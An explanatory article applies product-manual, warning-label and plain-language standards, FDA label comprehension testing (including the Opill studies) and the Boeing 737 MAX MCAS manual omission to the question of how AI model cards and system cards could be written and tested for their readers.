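# Product-manual and safety-warning standards applied to AI documentation and model cards

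## What manual and warning standards require

Information for use is everything a maker supplies to tell people how to use a product safely and correctly, such as a printed manual, a label on the casing or on-screen help. Makers of machines, medicines and aircraft write it under long-established standards, which are technical rules that expert committees agree on and publish. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) commonly publish two kinds of document about their products: the model card, a structured description of a model's intended use, performance and limits, and the system card, a longer report on a major model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Both grew out of research reporting and follow few of the rules for product manuals.

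Instructions for use, in the narrow sense, are the part of information for use that tells a reader what to do, such as the steps for changing a drill bit. The EU AI Act also uses the phrase as a legal term for the document that must accompany a high-risk AI system.

### Information as part of the product

The broadest manual standard is *Preparation of information for use (instructions for use) of products* (2019), which practitioners call 82079-1. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the engineers' association IEEE, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it jointly. Its scope runs from a can of paint to an oil refinery, and its examples include office software, web applications and software that controls other systems. A chatbot fits easily within that scope. The committee covered such different products in one document because, it reasoned,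 all readers are prone to error and misunderstand words and pictures in much the same ways whatever they have bought.

The standard treats information for use as part of the product. *Information for use of products*, Fleischer's article for technical writers, concludes that the quality of the information is therefore part of the quality of the product. On this view, a drill with a sound motor and a wrong manual is defective. The standard's introduction warns that defective information can cause harm and expose the supplier to prosecution or liability claims.

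Manual standards sort information for use into three types, according to what the reader does with it. People need to understand conceptual information, follow instructional information, and look up reference information when a question arises. A drill manual might explain what the torque setting does, give the steps for fitting a bit, and end with a table of speeds. These types are useful for judging AI documents, because a document can be rich in concepts and reference data and still give its reader no instructions to follow.

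The seven quality principles are completeness, minimalism, correctness, conciseness, consistency, comprehensibility and accessibility. Completeness and minimalism can conflict, and a writer can't balance them without knowing who will read the document. A service technician needs a wiring diagram that would be clutter to a homeowner. This is why the standards emphasize audience analysis, which means finding out who will read a document, what they know and what they must do with it. Fleischer says this analysis covers readers' tasks and goals, their skills, the technical terms they already know, the tools they have and where they work.

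The IEC/IEEE definition of intended use is also important. It covers the exhaustive range of functions or applications that the supplier has defined, and excludes anything the supplier has not listed. This works well for a drill, whose maker can list wood, plasterboard and soft metal, but much less well for a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and has no single intended use.

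The 2019 edition also regulates how the document is produced. In revising the 2012 edition, IEC/IEEE moved the preparation process and the methods for testing a document into the normative part, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must meet. The process begins with analysis and planning, where the maker determines the audiences, media, languages, sources of information and risks. Design and development follow, with review, editing and testing built in, and then production and distribution. The last stage, after publication, is sustainment, maintenance and improvement. Planning also includes configuration management, which means keeping track of which version of a document belongs to which version of a product. The document covers the product's whole life, from transport and installation through fault-finding and repair to disposal.

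An annex describes increasingly strict checks for evaluating a document. An assessor can verify that all the required content is there, then review at a desk whether the document would work, and finally test it with people. Fleischer reports that the evaluation for consumer products should include this last check, with participants who are new to both the product and its instructions. People who already know the product will fill gaps in the text without noticing them. A separate clause covers documentary evidence of the evaluation, which the maker can show afterwards.

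The standard ends by setting out professional competencies for authors at three levels of proficiency, with a further clause for translators. It defines a competent person as someone who has gained the knowledge and skill for a task through training, qualifications or experience. The committee had human writers in mind, and the definition does not obviously cover manuals drafted by software.

### Plain language

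IEC/IEEE ask for comprehensible text but leave most of the detail of clear writing to others. ISO's *Plain language* (2023), numbered 24495-1, supplies it. Plain language in this standard means wording, structure and design so clear that the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand what they find, and use it. Its four governing principles track that definition:

- **Relevant:** readers get what they need.
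- **Findable:** they can easily find it.
- **Understandable:** they can easily understand what they find.
- **Usable:** they can easily use the information.

The fourth principle is that readers can use the document. Following the guidelines for relevance, findability and understanding makes this likely, but ISO holds that only evaluation can ensure it. Authors should therefore check the document continually as they write, evaluate it further with readers and, as the published contents of ISO 24495-1 show, keep evaluating how readers use it afterwards.

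Under ISO's guidance on relevance, authors should learn about their readers by interviewing them, surveying them or reading research on them. They should ask why a person has opened the document, since someone following steps needs a different text from someone deciding whether to do something. They should also consider how much time readers have, how long they will stay focused, and their emotional state. When several audiences share a document and their needs conflict, the primary audience takes priority. ISO's example is the income tax form, where the taxpayer comes before the tax agency. Authors should leave out what readers do not need, but they must not use this as an excuse to hide what readers do need.

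Manuals should give instructions in chronological order. If a mistake in the procedure could cause damage or harm, the warning about what not to do should come before the instructions.

Little of ISO's plain language standard is about word choice. *ISO Plain language standard*, a web page by the International Plain Language Federation, counts roughly 485 ideas in the text, of which only 7% concern it. ISO also rejects mechanical measures such as readability formulas, which score a text by features like sentence length, in favour of whether readers succeed. A model card could therefore score well on a readability checker and still fall far short of the standard.

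### Signal words and what selects them

In the United States, the main standards for warnings are the Z535 series, seven standards from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Z535.4 covers labels on products, Z535.6 covers manuals and other printed matter, and Z535.7, new in 2024, covers electronic media. The international counterpart for labels is ISO 3864-2, which ISO (2016) last revised a decade ago.

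According to ANSI, a person who reads a good label should learn what the specific hazard is, how serious it is, what will probably happen to someone who encounters it, and how to avoid it. Hasty writers leave out the last three. A hazard statement names the hazard, its consequence and the way to avoid it, and begins with a signal word that shows how serious the hazard is.

| Signal word | ANSI colour | What follows if nobody avoids the hazard |
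|---|---|---|
| DANGER | Red | Death or serious injury will result |
| WARNING | Orange | Death or serious injury could result |
| CAUTION | Yellow | Minor or moderate injury could result |
| NOTICE | Blue | No bodily injury, but for example damage to equipment |

Choosing a signal word requires a risk assessment. ISO defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and the signal word reflects both. Geoffrey Peckham, who chaired the ANSI committee at the time, explained the method in his 2014 In Compliance column, *Designing Effective Product Safety Labels*. The manufacturer first identifies the worst credible injury. If it is minor or moderate, the word is CAUTION. If it is death or serious injury, the word is DANGER when the injury will happen unless someone avoids the hazard, and WARNING when it could happen. Peckham would reserve DANGER for the most extreme situations,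 which is sensible because a word that appears on every label soon stops being informative.

Two careful makers could choose different signal words for the same hazard, because the procedure has only two levels of likelihood, "will" and "could", and Peckham concedes that each company must decide where a moderate injury ends and a serious one begins. ISO's version is looser still, since a maker who shows severity must use the coloured panel but may omit the word.

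ANSI's severity scale also measures only bodily injury. If an AI system leaks a customer's records or gives a small business false tax advice, the strongest label available is a blue NOTICE, which is also used for reminders to oil a bearing. Anyone adapting the signal words for AI would have to rebuild the severity scale first.

A warning's placement matters as much as its content. ANSI's manual standard distinguishes four types of safety message, none of which it requires writers to use. Supplemental directives point to other messages, as in "read all instructions before use". Grouped messages appear together in a safety section, section messages apply to a whole part of the manual, and embedded messages appear within the steps of a particular procedure. *Product Manuals in Focus*, an *In Compliance* advice column for manufacturers, says users flip past the grouped messages at the front.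 It recommends sorting them under headings such as "Electrical Hazards" and replacing generic good practice ("Keep the floor clear of debris") with hazards specific to the product.

Most of these requirements were written for paper. ANSI wrote Z535.7 because screens behave differently. Users can reach a page of an app by several routes and in any order, so the maker can't be sure they will see a warning before the content it applies to. The maker also doesn't fully control how a message looks, because that depends on the device and its settings. But electronic information can update itself and respond to the user's situation, which print can't do. A warning inside a chatbot is this kind of electronic information, not a printed label.

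### Why the warning comes last

Safety engineers treat even a perfect warning as the weakest safety measure. The rule comes from ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety. Keyence's *3-step Method*, a guide from a sensor manufacturer, sets out the standard's order of priority: make the design inherently safe, then add safeguards and complementary protective measures, and only then rely on information for use. For an angle grinder, a hand-held tool that spins a cutting disc, the designer can first wire the motor so that it never restarts by itself after a power cut, then cover most of the disc with a metal guard. The manual deals with the residual risk, which is the risk left after those measures.

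The order is based on how each measure can fail. In an earlier edition of the standard, ISO (2003) explained that protection built into the machine is likely to keep working. Guards are less dependable because even a good one can break down or be bypassed by the people it protects, and users may ignore the manual. A warning works only if someone sees, understands, believes and acts on it every time. Experiments are needed to find out how often people do so, but the ranking holds as long as they sometimes don't.

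A maker therefore cannot use a warning as a substitute for fixing a design problem. IDEC, which makes safety switches, tells machine builders that supplying only information for use is not permitted. Readers of AI documents can likewise check whether a warning is the only measure a developer has taken. If a developer writes that its model is not for medical advice, but the model still answers medical questions, the statement is a third-step measure used alone. Training the model to handle such questions safely would be a design change, and filtering its output would be a guard.

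The order of measures requires a developer to try design and guards before turning to a warning, but it allows for risks that those measures can't reasonably remove. This allowance addresses an objection to applying the rule to AI. A guard on a grinder takes nothing away from the person cutting a pipe, whereas a filter on a general-purpose model also blocks harmless requests, so the model's developer may have better reasons to leave a risk in place and warn about it. A document could record that the developer tried the other measures first.

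### A caution rewritten

Suppose the grinder's manual contains this line, on a page of general safety advice near the front:

> CAUTION: Take care when changing the disc.

Nobody could call it false. But it names no hazard and no consequence, and "take care" is not an action that anyone can perform. The signal word is wrong as well. To change the disc a person has to put their fingers where the guard can't protect them, and if the motor starts at that moment the injury is serious. It happens only if something trips the switch, so the injury could follow rather than will follow, and the right word is WARNING. Here is the same advice rewritten for a home user who has never changed a disc, and moved into the procedure itself:

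> **WARNING**
> The grinder can start while your fingers are on the disc. A spinning disc can cut off a finger. Unplug the grinder before you touch the disc.
>
> **To change the disc:**
> 1. Switch the grinder off and wait until the disc stops.
> 2. Unplug the grinder.
> 3. Hold down the spindle lock and unscrew the nut with the spanner from the box.
> 4. Lift off the old disc, put on the new one and tighten the nut.
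> 5. Let go of the spindle lock, then plug the grinder in again.

The warning's three sentences state the hazard, its consequence and how to avoid it, in that order. The warning comes before the steps, as ISO's plain-language guidance recommends, and step 2 repeats how to avoid the hazard, so a reader who skips the box still sees it. The warning is several times longer than the old line, but this is consistent with minimalism because the old line gave the reader nothing to use.

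The maker should give the page and an unplugged grinder to people who have never used one and watch where they hesitate. The page also needs to identify the grinder model it covers, because step 3 will be wrong if next year's grinder has a disc that clips on without a nut.

### Model cards and system cards

AI documentation looks quite different from a product manual. A model card is a structured document about one AI model, in a format proposed in 2019 by a group of researchers, mostly at Google. It typically records who made the model, its intended uses, how it performed on which tests, and where it falls short. A system card is longer, often with many pages of test results. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with a major model to report its capabilities, the safety tests they ran and the safeguards they added. The terms overlap, and Google has used "model card" for reports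 on its own leading models.

The developer's own staff write both model cards and system cards. Under EU law, a developer that supplies its system to others is a provider, and an organisation or professional that uses the system in its own work is a deployer. The readership is harder to define. Engineers who want to build on a model read its model card, as do researchers comparing it with other models. Outside safety researchers, officials and journalists read system cards. Chatbot users and deployers who offer chatbots to customers have an interest in both documents, but few cards are written mainly for them. In IEC/IEEE's terms, the cards contain mostly conceptual and reference information, with little instruction.

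A research report should describe methods and results, and a table of test scores is useful to other researchers. But the same document causes problems when it is the only one a deployer can rely on.

### The six requirements and their force

These standards set six core requirements for a document, and all six apply as readily to a system card as to a grinder manual.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Where it comes from |
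|---|---|---|
| Defined reader | The maker has decided who will read the document and found out what they know and must do | IEC/IEEE 82079-1 (target audiences); ISO 24495-1 (identifying readers and their purpose) |
| Task-based steps | Instructions follow the reader's task, in the order of doing | IEC/IEEE 82079-1 (step-by-step instructions); ISO 24495-1 (chronological order) |
| Complete hazard statements | Each warning names the hazard, its consequence and how to avoid it, under a fitting signal word | ANSI Z535.4 and Z535.6; ISO 3864-2 |
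| Plain language | The intended readers can find, understand and use what they need | ISO 24495-1; IEC/IEEE 82079-1 (comprehensibility) |
| Testing on readers | People from the intended audience have tried the document | IEC/IEEE 82079-1 (empirical evaluation); ISO 24495-1 (evaluation with readers) |
| Maintained document | The text matches the current version of the product | IEC/IEEE 82079-1 (configuration management and maintenance) |

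The list leaves out, among other things, accessibility, the competence of the writers, and the order of safety measures, which applies to the product before anyone starts to write. The sixth requirement has the narrowest support, since it rests almost entirely on 82079-1, and it is also the hardest to meet for an AI model that is updated often.

None of these standards is a law. IEEE describes the use of its documents as wholly voluntary, and neither IEC nor IEEE certifies that anyone has complied. 82079-1 is a horizontal standard, written mainly for other committees to build on, and by its own terms its contents do not apply unless another publication refers to or includes them. Much of it consists of requirements, so a maker who claims to follow it can fail to comply. ISO 24495-1 instead gives guidelines on what authors "should" do, which makes noncompliance much harder to prove.

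Voluntary standards can gain force from outside requirements. In April 2020 the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC adopted 82079-1, which obliged its national members to publish it as a national standard within six months but placed no duty on manufacturers. Fleischer notes that some customers may require companies bidding to write the documents for large industrial products to follow the standard's process rules. Legislators can also write their own scheme, as in US pesticide rules, which require signal words and tie them to toxicity categories.

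The strongest link between standards and law in Europe is the harmonised standard. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited such a standard, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The catalogue of Estonia's standards body lists no directive or regulation for the IEC/IEEE edition of 82079-1. Machinery safety standards are closer to legislation, and the 2025 draft revision of ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery*, has an annex that maps its clauses to EU law. An AI developer would not break any rule just by ignoring every standard in the table.

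## Over-the-counter medicine labels tested on readers

US makers of over-the-counter medicines have much less freedom in labeling their products than AI developers do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the headings on the labels, and it can keep a drug prescription-only until the maker shows that ordinary people understand the label well enough to use the drug without a doctor's help.

### The Drug Facts label

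FDA's *Over-The-Counter Human Drugs; Labeling Requirements* (1999) gave all over-the-counter medicines one standard label, the boxed Drug Facts panel. Its headings come in a fixed order: active ingredient, purpose, uses, warnings, directions, other information, inactive ingredients and, in many cases, a telephone number for questions. A shopper who has found the dose on one packet therefore knows where to look on every other. The current text of the rule, in eCFR's *Labeling Requirements for Over-the-Counter Drugs*, requires type of at least 6-point on most packets and no more than 39 characters per inch. Nothing else, not even a bar code, may interrupt the panel.

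The rule also fixes the wording of the main subheadings under "Warnings":

| Subheading | What the maker lists under it |
|---|---|
| Do not use | Cases where the reader should not take the drug at all, or not without a doctor's prior diagnosis |
| Ask a doctor before use if you have | Existing conditions and symptoms |
| Ask a doctor or pharmacist before use if you are | Interactions with other drugs and with food |
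| When using this product | Side effects, and things to avoid, such as alcohol or driving |
| Stop use and ask a doctor if | Signs of a reaction that means stopping at once |

Drug Facts labels sort hazards under subheadings by what the reader should do, and use signal words only in flammability warnings. This looks like a better approach for AI documents than ANSI's ranking of hazards by signal word, because it doesn't need a scale of bodily injury. A model card could have "Do not use" and "Stop and ask a professional if" lists whether the harm is a wrong dose or a wrong tax return.

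### How a label comprehension study works

US law classes a drug as misbranded if its required information is not in terms "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual", and FDA regulations extend this standard to people with low comprehension. A label comprehension study tests whether a draft label meets the standard. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains how to run one. Its advice is not binding, but the agency can require a study, for instance before a drug first goes on sale without a prescription or when a maker wants to add a warning.

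The maker first chooses the primary messages, which are those that would harm patients most if misunderstood. It sets a target for each one, such as 90% of readers understanding it, before anyone sees the results. Less important messages need no target, and some need no test.

FDA wants researchers to recruit a broad mix of people, including some with no interest in the drug and enough weak readers to match their share of the US population. Researchers should measure literacy with a short validated test, because years of schooling are a poor measure of it. The agency also recommends writing the label at the reading level of a nine- to eleven-year-old.

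The interviews can take place in a shopping mall. Participants keep the label in front of them because the interview isn't testing their memory, and many of the questions require them to apply the label to an invented person. In one of the FDA's examples, participants are told the age and weight of Jennifer's son and asked how many teaspoons he should have. If a question has only two possible answers, the interviewer also asks why they chose theirs, because a guess is right half the time. The FDA advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer because it sounds responsible, so people who don't know the answer will pick it.

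A message passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the sample, is above the target. If the target is 90% and 368 of 400 people (92%) answer correctly, the lower end is about 89% and the message fails. With 376 correct answers (94%), the lower end is about 91% and the message passes. Interviewers record wrong answers word for word and ask why people gave them, so the maker can see what to change before testing again.

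### Opill, a contraceptive pill without a prescription

The daily contraceptive pill Opill went through all of this and two further kinds of study. Its active ingredient, norgestrel, was a prescription contraceptive from 1973 until 2005, when its owner stopped selling it for business reasons. HRA Pharma bought the rights in 2015 and ran 14 consumer studies over seven years to develop a label for over-the-counter sale.

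Interviewers questioned 703 people aged 11 to 50 by video for the main comprehension study. *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill* (Grindlay, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of the 14 primary messages met the 90% threshold, and that at least 85% of participants understood each of the other five. The FDA's figures are lower. *Decisional Memorandum* (Murry, 2023), which explains the agency's decision, reports 83% comprehension of what to do after a late or missed tablet and 76% comprehension of the warning that Opill is not a morning-after pill. Grindlay and colleagues counted "correct or acceptable" answers, so stricter marking by the FDA may explain the gap.

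In response to these failures, the FDA's reviewers recommended printing advice about missed tablets on the blister pack, where a user is likely to notice that she has missed one, and a statement on the front of the box that Opill is not an emergency contraceptive. The company agreed to both. Murry mentions no further test of the added wording, so it may have reached shops untested.

Applying a warning to oneself is harder than understanding it. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) describes studies in which people read the label and decide whether the drug is right for them, given their own health. The maker can score everyone's choices together or score only the people who should refuse the drug, and the results can look very different. *Evaluation of consumer self-selection of a proposed over-the-counter, progestin-only daily oral contraceptive* (Sober,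 Bradford and colleagues) reports on 1,772 people, of whom 102 should not have used Opill according to the label. Only 66 of the 102 (65%) chose correctly. The other 36 were just 2% of all participants, so their errors would barely change a score for the whole group. FDA (2023) accordingly treats people's ability to rule themselves out as the critical measure.

Some of the 36 may have been in little danger. HRA Pharma had three independent obstetrician-gynaecologists judge whether the pill was medically acceptable for each person who chose it against the label's advice. The FDA was still concerned about breast cancer, because the hormone can stimulate some tumours and only two of the 1,772 participants had a history of the disease. The company therefore wrote a more specific warning and tested it on 206 people with current or past breast cancer. It counted 97% of their decisions as correct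 and the FDA counted 95%, with the lower end of the interval above 90% in both cases.

An actual-use study follows people who take the drug home. In the Opill study, 883 people used the pill for up to 24 weeks and recorded their tablets in an electronic diary. *A review of recommendations, efficacy, and patient safety for over-the-counter norgestrel* reports that 85% said they took it correctly on at least 85% of days. However, 30% of participants reported taking more tablets than the study had given them, and neither HRA Pharma nor the FDA could establish why. The company reran the analysis without these people and reached the same conclusion. But 39% of the remaining participants had reported taking more than one tablet on at least one day, and Murry concluded that the study did not provide reliable data on consistent daily use.

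The FDA approved Opill anyway, in July 2023. Murry expected perhaps seven or more pregnancies a year for every 100 users, compared with 14 to 28 for the condoms and spermicides already sold over the counter. She also took some reassurance from the comprehension study, in which over 90% of participants understood that they should take the pill every day. The decision was reasonable, but the agency used evidence about understanding to fill a gap in the evidence about behaviour.

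The FDA also recorded which draft of the label each study used. Participants in the actual-use study took Opill home with version F, the breast cancer study used version G, and HRA Pharma submitted version H for approval. This means no one in the actual-use study had the label that the company was asking the FDA to approve.

### The drug facts box

The Drug Facts label has no heading for how well a drug works. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School designed the drug facts box to supply this information. Despite its similar name, the box is a separate one-page table that gives the numbers for a prescription drug's benefits and harms side by side.

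They reported two randomised trials of the box in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2009. According to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*, 231 adults aged 35 to 70 were in a trial of adverts for two heartburn drugs, and 219 were in a trial of adverts for two drugs that prevent heart disease. MedPath's *The Drug Facts Box*, a copy of the heart trial's registration, shows that the researchers found participants by dialling random telephone numbers. In each trial, one group saw adverts with the box and the other saw adverts with the standard small-print summary.

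| Trial | What participants had to do | With the box | Standard summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Recognise that one drug was a lot more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Heartburn | Choose the better drug | about 70% | 30% |
| Heart disease | Say how much the statin reduced heart-attack risk | 72% | 9% |

The figures on understanding come from the school's magazine, Dartmouth Medicine, and those on choice come from *Profs say fact boxes needed for drug ads* (2009) in the student newspaper, The Dartmouth. In the heart trial, 65% of people who saw the standard summary overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

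These large effects don't show that a table is much better than prose. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) objected that most studies of such boxes had compared them with documents that did not contain the same information, such as small print that left out a drug's benefit. They gave 2,305 UK adults either a box or a text with identical content, about the flu vaccine or antibiotics for ear infections. People with the box answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, against 69.7% with the text. Six weeks later the gap in what they remembered had shrunk to two percentage points, and the format never clearly changed which treatment people would recommend to a relative.

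The questions differed between the trials, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the gain at Dartmouth came from printing the numbers at all. AI developers already publish plenty of tables, but it matters more whether the tables contain the figure a reader needs, such as how often the model gets that reader's kind of question wrong. Readers can misunderstand even a good figure. Some participants in the trial by Brick and colleagues took "out of 100 people" to mean that the researchers had studied only 100 people.

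### When people don't read the label

Participants in a comprehension study are given the label and asked about it, but people who buy the medicine may not read it. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, cite a survey in which only 48% of people said they always read the instructions before taking an over-the-counter painkiller. In another survey, 42% said they read everything on the label when taking a medicine for the first time.

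Understanding each line of a label may not be enough, because using a drug correctly can mean combining several lines. Over 90% of participants in a comprehension study understood the individual facts about the cholesterol drug lovastatin. In an actual-use study, FDA reviewers found that only 3 of the 209 people who thought they could start taking it at once were right on every criterion on the label. Results were better for the heartburn drug omeprazole, but 21% of its users didn't follow the directions, even though 91% of participants in a comprehension study had understood that they should take it for 14 days.

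Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, report on a test of the FDA's label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Of 710 participants, 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81.1% got the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help right. This is a reason for writers of instructions to test a complete task as well as its separate steps.

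Yang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of medicine information. Few measured medication errors, adverse drug events, hospital admissions or deaths, and none directly showed a reduction in them. The case for reader testing therefore rests on better understanding, and its effect on safety is still mostly inferred.

### What the testing depends on

Medicines are unusually easy to test in this way. A medicine's formulation stays the same, so a label that people understood in the study still describes the tablets in the shop. Its set dose gives researchers a definite right answer to score, and it has few enough uses and dangers that HRA Pharma could pick out 14 messages as the most important. The FDA also chooses which drugs are eligible. According to its slides for the Opill meeting, over-the-counter sale is limited to drugs with a low potential for misuse that people can choose, use and stop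 using with the label alone. Catlin and Brass call the overall safety record of these drugs outstanding, and this selection probably explains part of that record. It works like the design step that comes before any warning in machine safety. The agency can also refuse to allow over-the-counter sale, which gives a company a reason to spend seven years on a label.

A general-purpose AI model has none of these advantages in full. Its developer may update it within weeks of a study. The model can answer the same question differently on different days, so it has no equivalent of a correct dose. The developer doesn't have to show any regulator that readers understood the system card before releasing the model. The hardest problem is the open-ended range of uses, because nobody can list the 14 most dangerous misunderstandings of a product that people consult about homework, tax and chest pain.

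But a developer could test the few messages that apply to every use, such as the warning that the model can confidently state something false. An interviewer might show people the notice and ask: "Ana's chatbot has told her how much paracetamol to give her baby. According to the notice, what should she do next?" Many people would say "ask a doctor" without reading the notice, so the answers would need careful marking. A study the size of Opill's, with about 700 interviews, would cost a large AI company very little, and the company could repeat it whenever the notice changed.

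Narrower AI products are more like medicines. Researchers have already designed a "Model Facts" label for clinical AI tools, which usually do one job. A pharmacy chain whose chatbot only handles repeat prescriptions knows its customers, the chatbot's few uses and the mistakes that would hurt someone, so it could run a comprehension study much as HRA Pharma did.

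## The function missing from the Boeing 737 MAX manual

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in May 2017, changed while Boeing was still deciding what its manual would contain, whereas a medicine stays the same after its maker has tested the label. The manual left out software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Most pilots learned of the software only after a crash killed 189 people.

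Much of the evidence comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. The report harshly criticizes both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. But it quotes the internal emails behind many of its findings, so readers who distrust its conclusions can still use the evidence.

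### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground. In some manoeuvres this made the nose tend to rise. An aircraft can stall, meaning its wings lose lift, if the angle at which they meet the air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor near the nose showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

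Each MAX has two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one on each flight. Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the control column.

### How MCAS left the manual

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX with no more than FAA Level B training, which pilots can complete on a computer without a flight simulator. In May 2013 a Boeing team complained in a company database that "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money in changed manuals and training. The team agreed to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. According to the meeting minutes, emphasising that MCAS was new could bring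 "greater certification and training impact".

At that stage MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet. Then test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. At about 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS work at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, roughly four times as far.

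Just over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the Flight Crew Operations Manual and the training material. The email described the function as "completely transparent to the flight crew" and said it worked far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. In January 2017, Boeing also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the table listing the differences between the old 737 and the new one.

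Boeing denies that it hid anything. It told the committee that its staff had informed the FAA many times of MCAS's wider operating range, and that FAA personnel had watched the expanded system in flight tests. This account is compatible with the omission of MCAS from the manual, because the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found that information about the system had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another.

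### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor that showed an angle of attack about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the sequence of events from the flight recorder. The captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's.

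After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected it with the trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed again. It did this more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots fully corrected every push except the last few, which they corrected only in part. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off.

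A different crew had survived the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several pushes they noticed the stabiliser was moving by itself, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. He reconnected it, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected it again. The crew worked through three checklists and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about a warning light and mismatched airspeed and altitude readings, all side effects of the bad sensor.

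### A bulletin that did not name MCAS

On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that accurately described nose-down movements of up to ten seconds that could restart five seconds after a pilot stopped correcting them. It instructed crews to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which includes setting both cutout switches. The FAA issued a similar emergency directive the next day and warned of "possible impact with terrain". Neither document named MCAS, although the FAA had included the name in a draft before deleting it.

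The bulletin's list of nine signs of a faulty sensor could also mislead pilots. One sign was an alert that the two sensors disagreed, "if the AOA indicator option is installed". That alert was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but a software error meant it worked on fewer than 20% of them. Boeing had known this since August 2017 and had prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it.

Boeing did not send a message explaining MCAS until 10 November, after many airlines had asked for more information. Later that month, Boeing officials met with the American Airlines pilots' union. One union official said the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

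### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second crash was on 10 March 2019, four months after the bulletin. Shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, the captain corrected only part of the movement, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and appear from the recorder data to have used them, as the directive required.

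But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The switches that disable MCAS also disable the pilots' own electric trim. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim corrections, which suggests someone had reconnected the motor. The directive told crews to leave it off for the rest of the flight. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

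Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days. In October 2019 a senior Boeing engineer, John Hamilton, told the committee that pilots wanted more information and that Boeing would add it to the manuals. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle rose too high. The FAA also required revised emergency checklists and simulator training, which Boeing had set out to avoid.

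### The case for a shorter manual

Boeing's argument for the omission resembles the minimalism that manual standards recommend. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, said the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, not to "educate them on the system details". On this view, a pilot whose stabiliser is moving by mistake doesn't need to know which software is moving it, because the checklist is the same. The FAA left MCAS out of the directive partly because it feared that an unfamiliar name would confuse crews. It wanted them to recognise a runaway stabiliser, not to "troubleshoot MCAS".

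This is a serious argument. No manual can describe every line of an airliner's software, and the pilots who complained did not ask for that much detail. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight also landed using an existing checklist, without knowing about MCAS.

The argument depends, however, on pilots recognising an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser, and doing so quickly. Boeing made several assumptions about this, which look poor beside the evidence that the NTSB and the committee collected:

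| What Boeing assumed | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Pilots respond within about four seconds | In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten |
| They recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser | MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, and stopped whenever a pilot trimmed |
| Repeated activation is no worse than a single one | On the Lion Air flight MCAS activated more than 20 times, until the crew no longer fully cancelled it |
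| Pilots can level the aircraft with the column alone, or with trim | Indonesian investigators found the column too heavy to move after two activations that nobody had countered |

The panel of regulators found no studies to support the reaction times in the FAA's guidance. Boeing had run simulator tests in which its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. The tests were unrealistic because they did not simulate the failed sensor, so the pilots did not also have to interpret a shaking column and disagreeing instruments, as the pilots in both crashes did. The naloxone label study found a similar but smaller gap between performance on single steps and on whole tasks.

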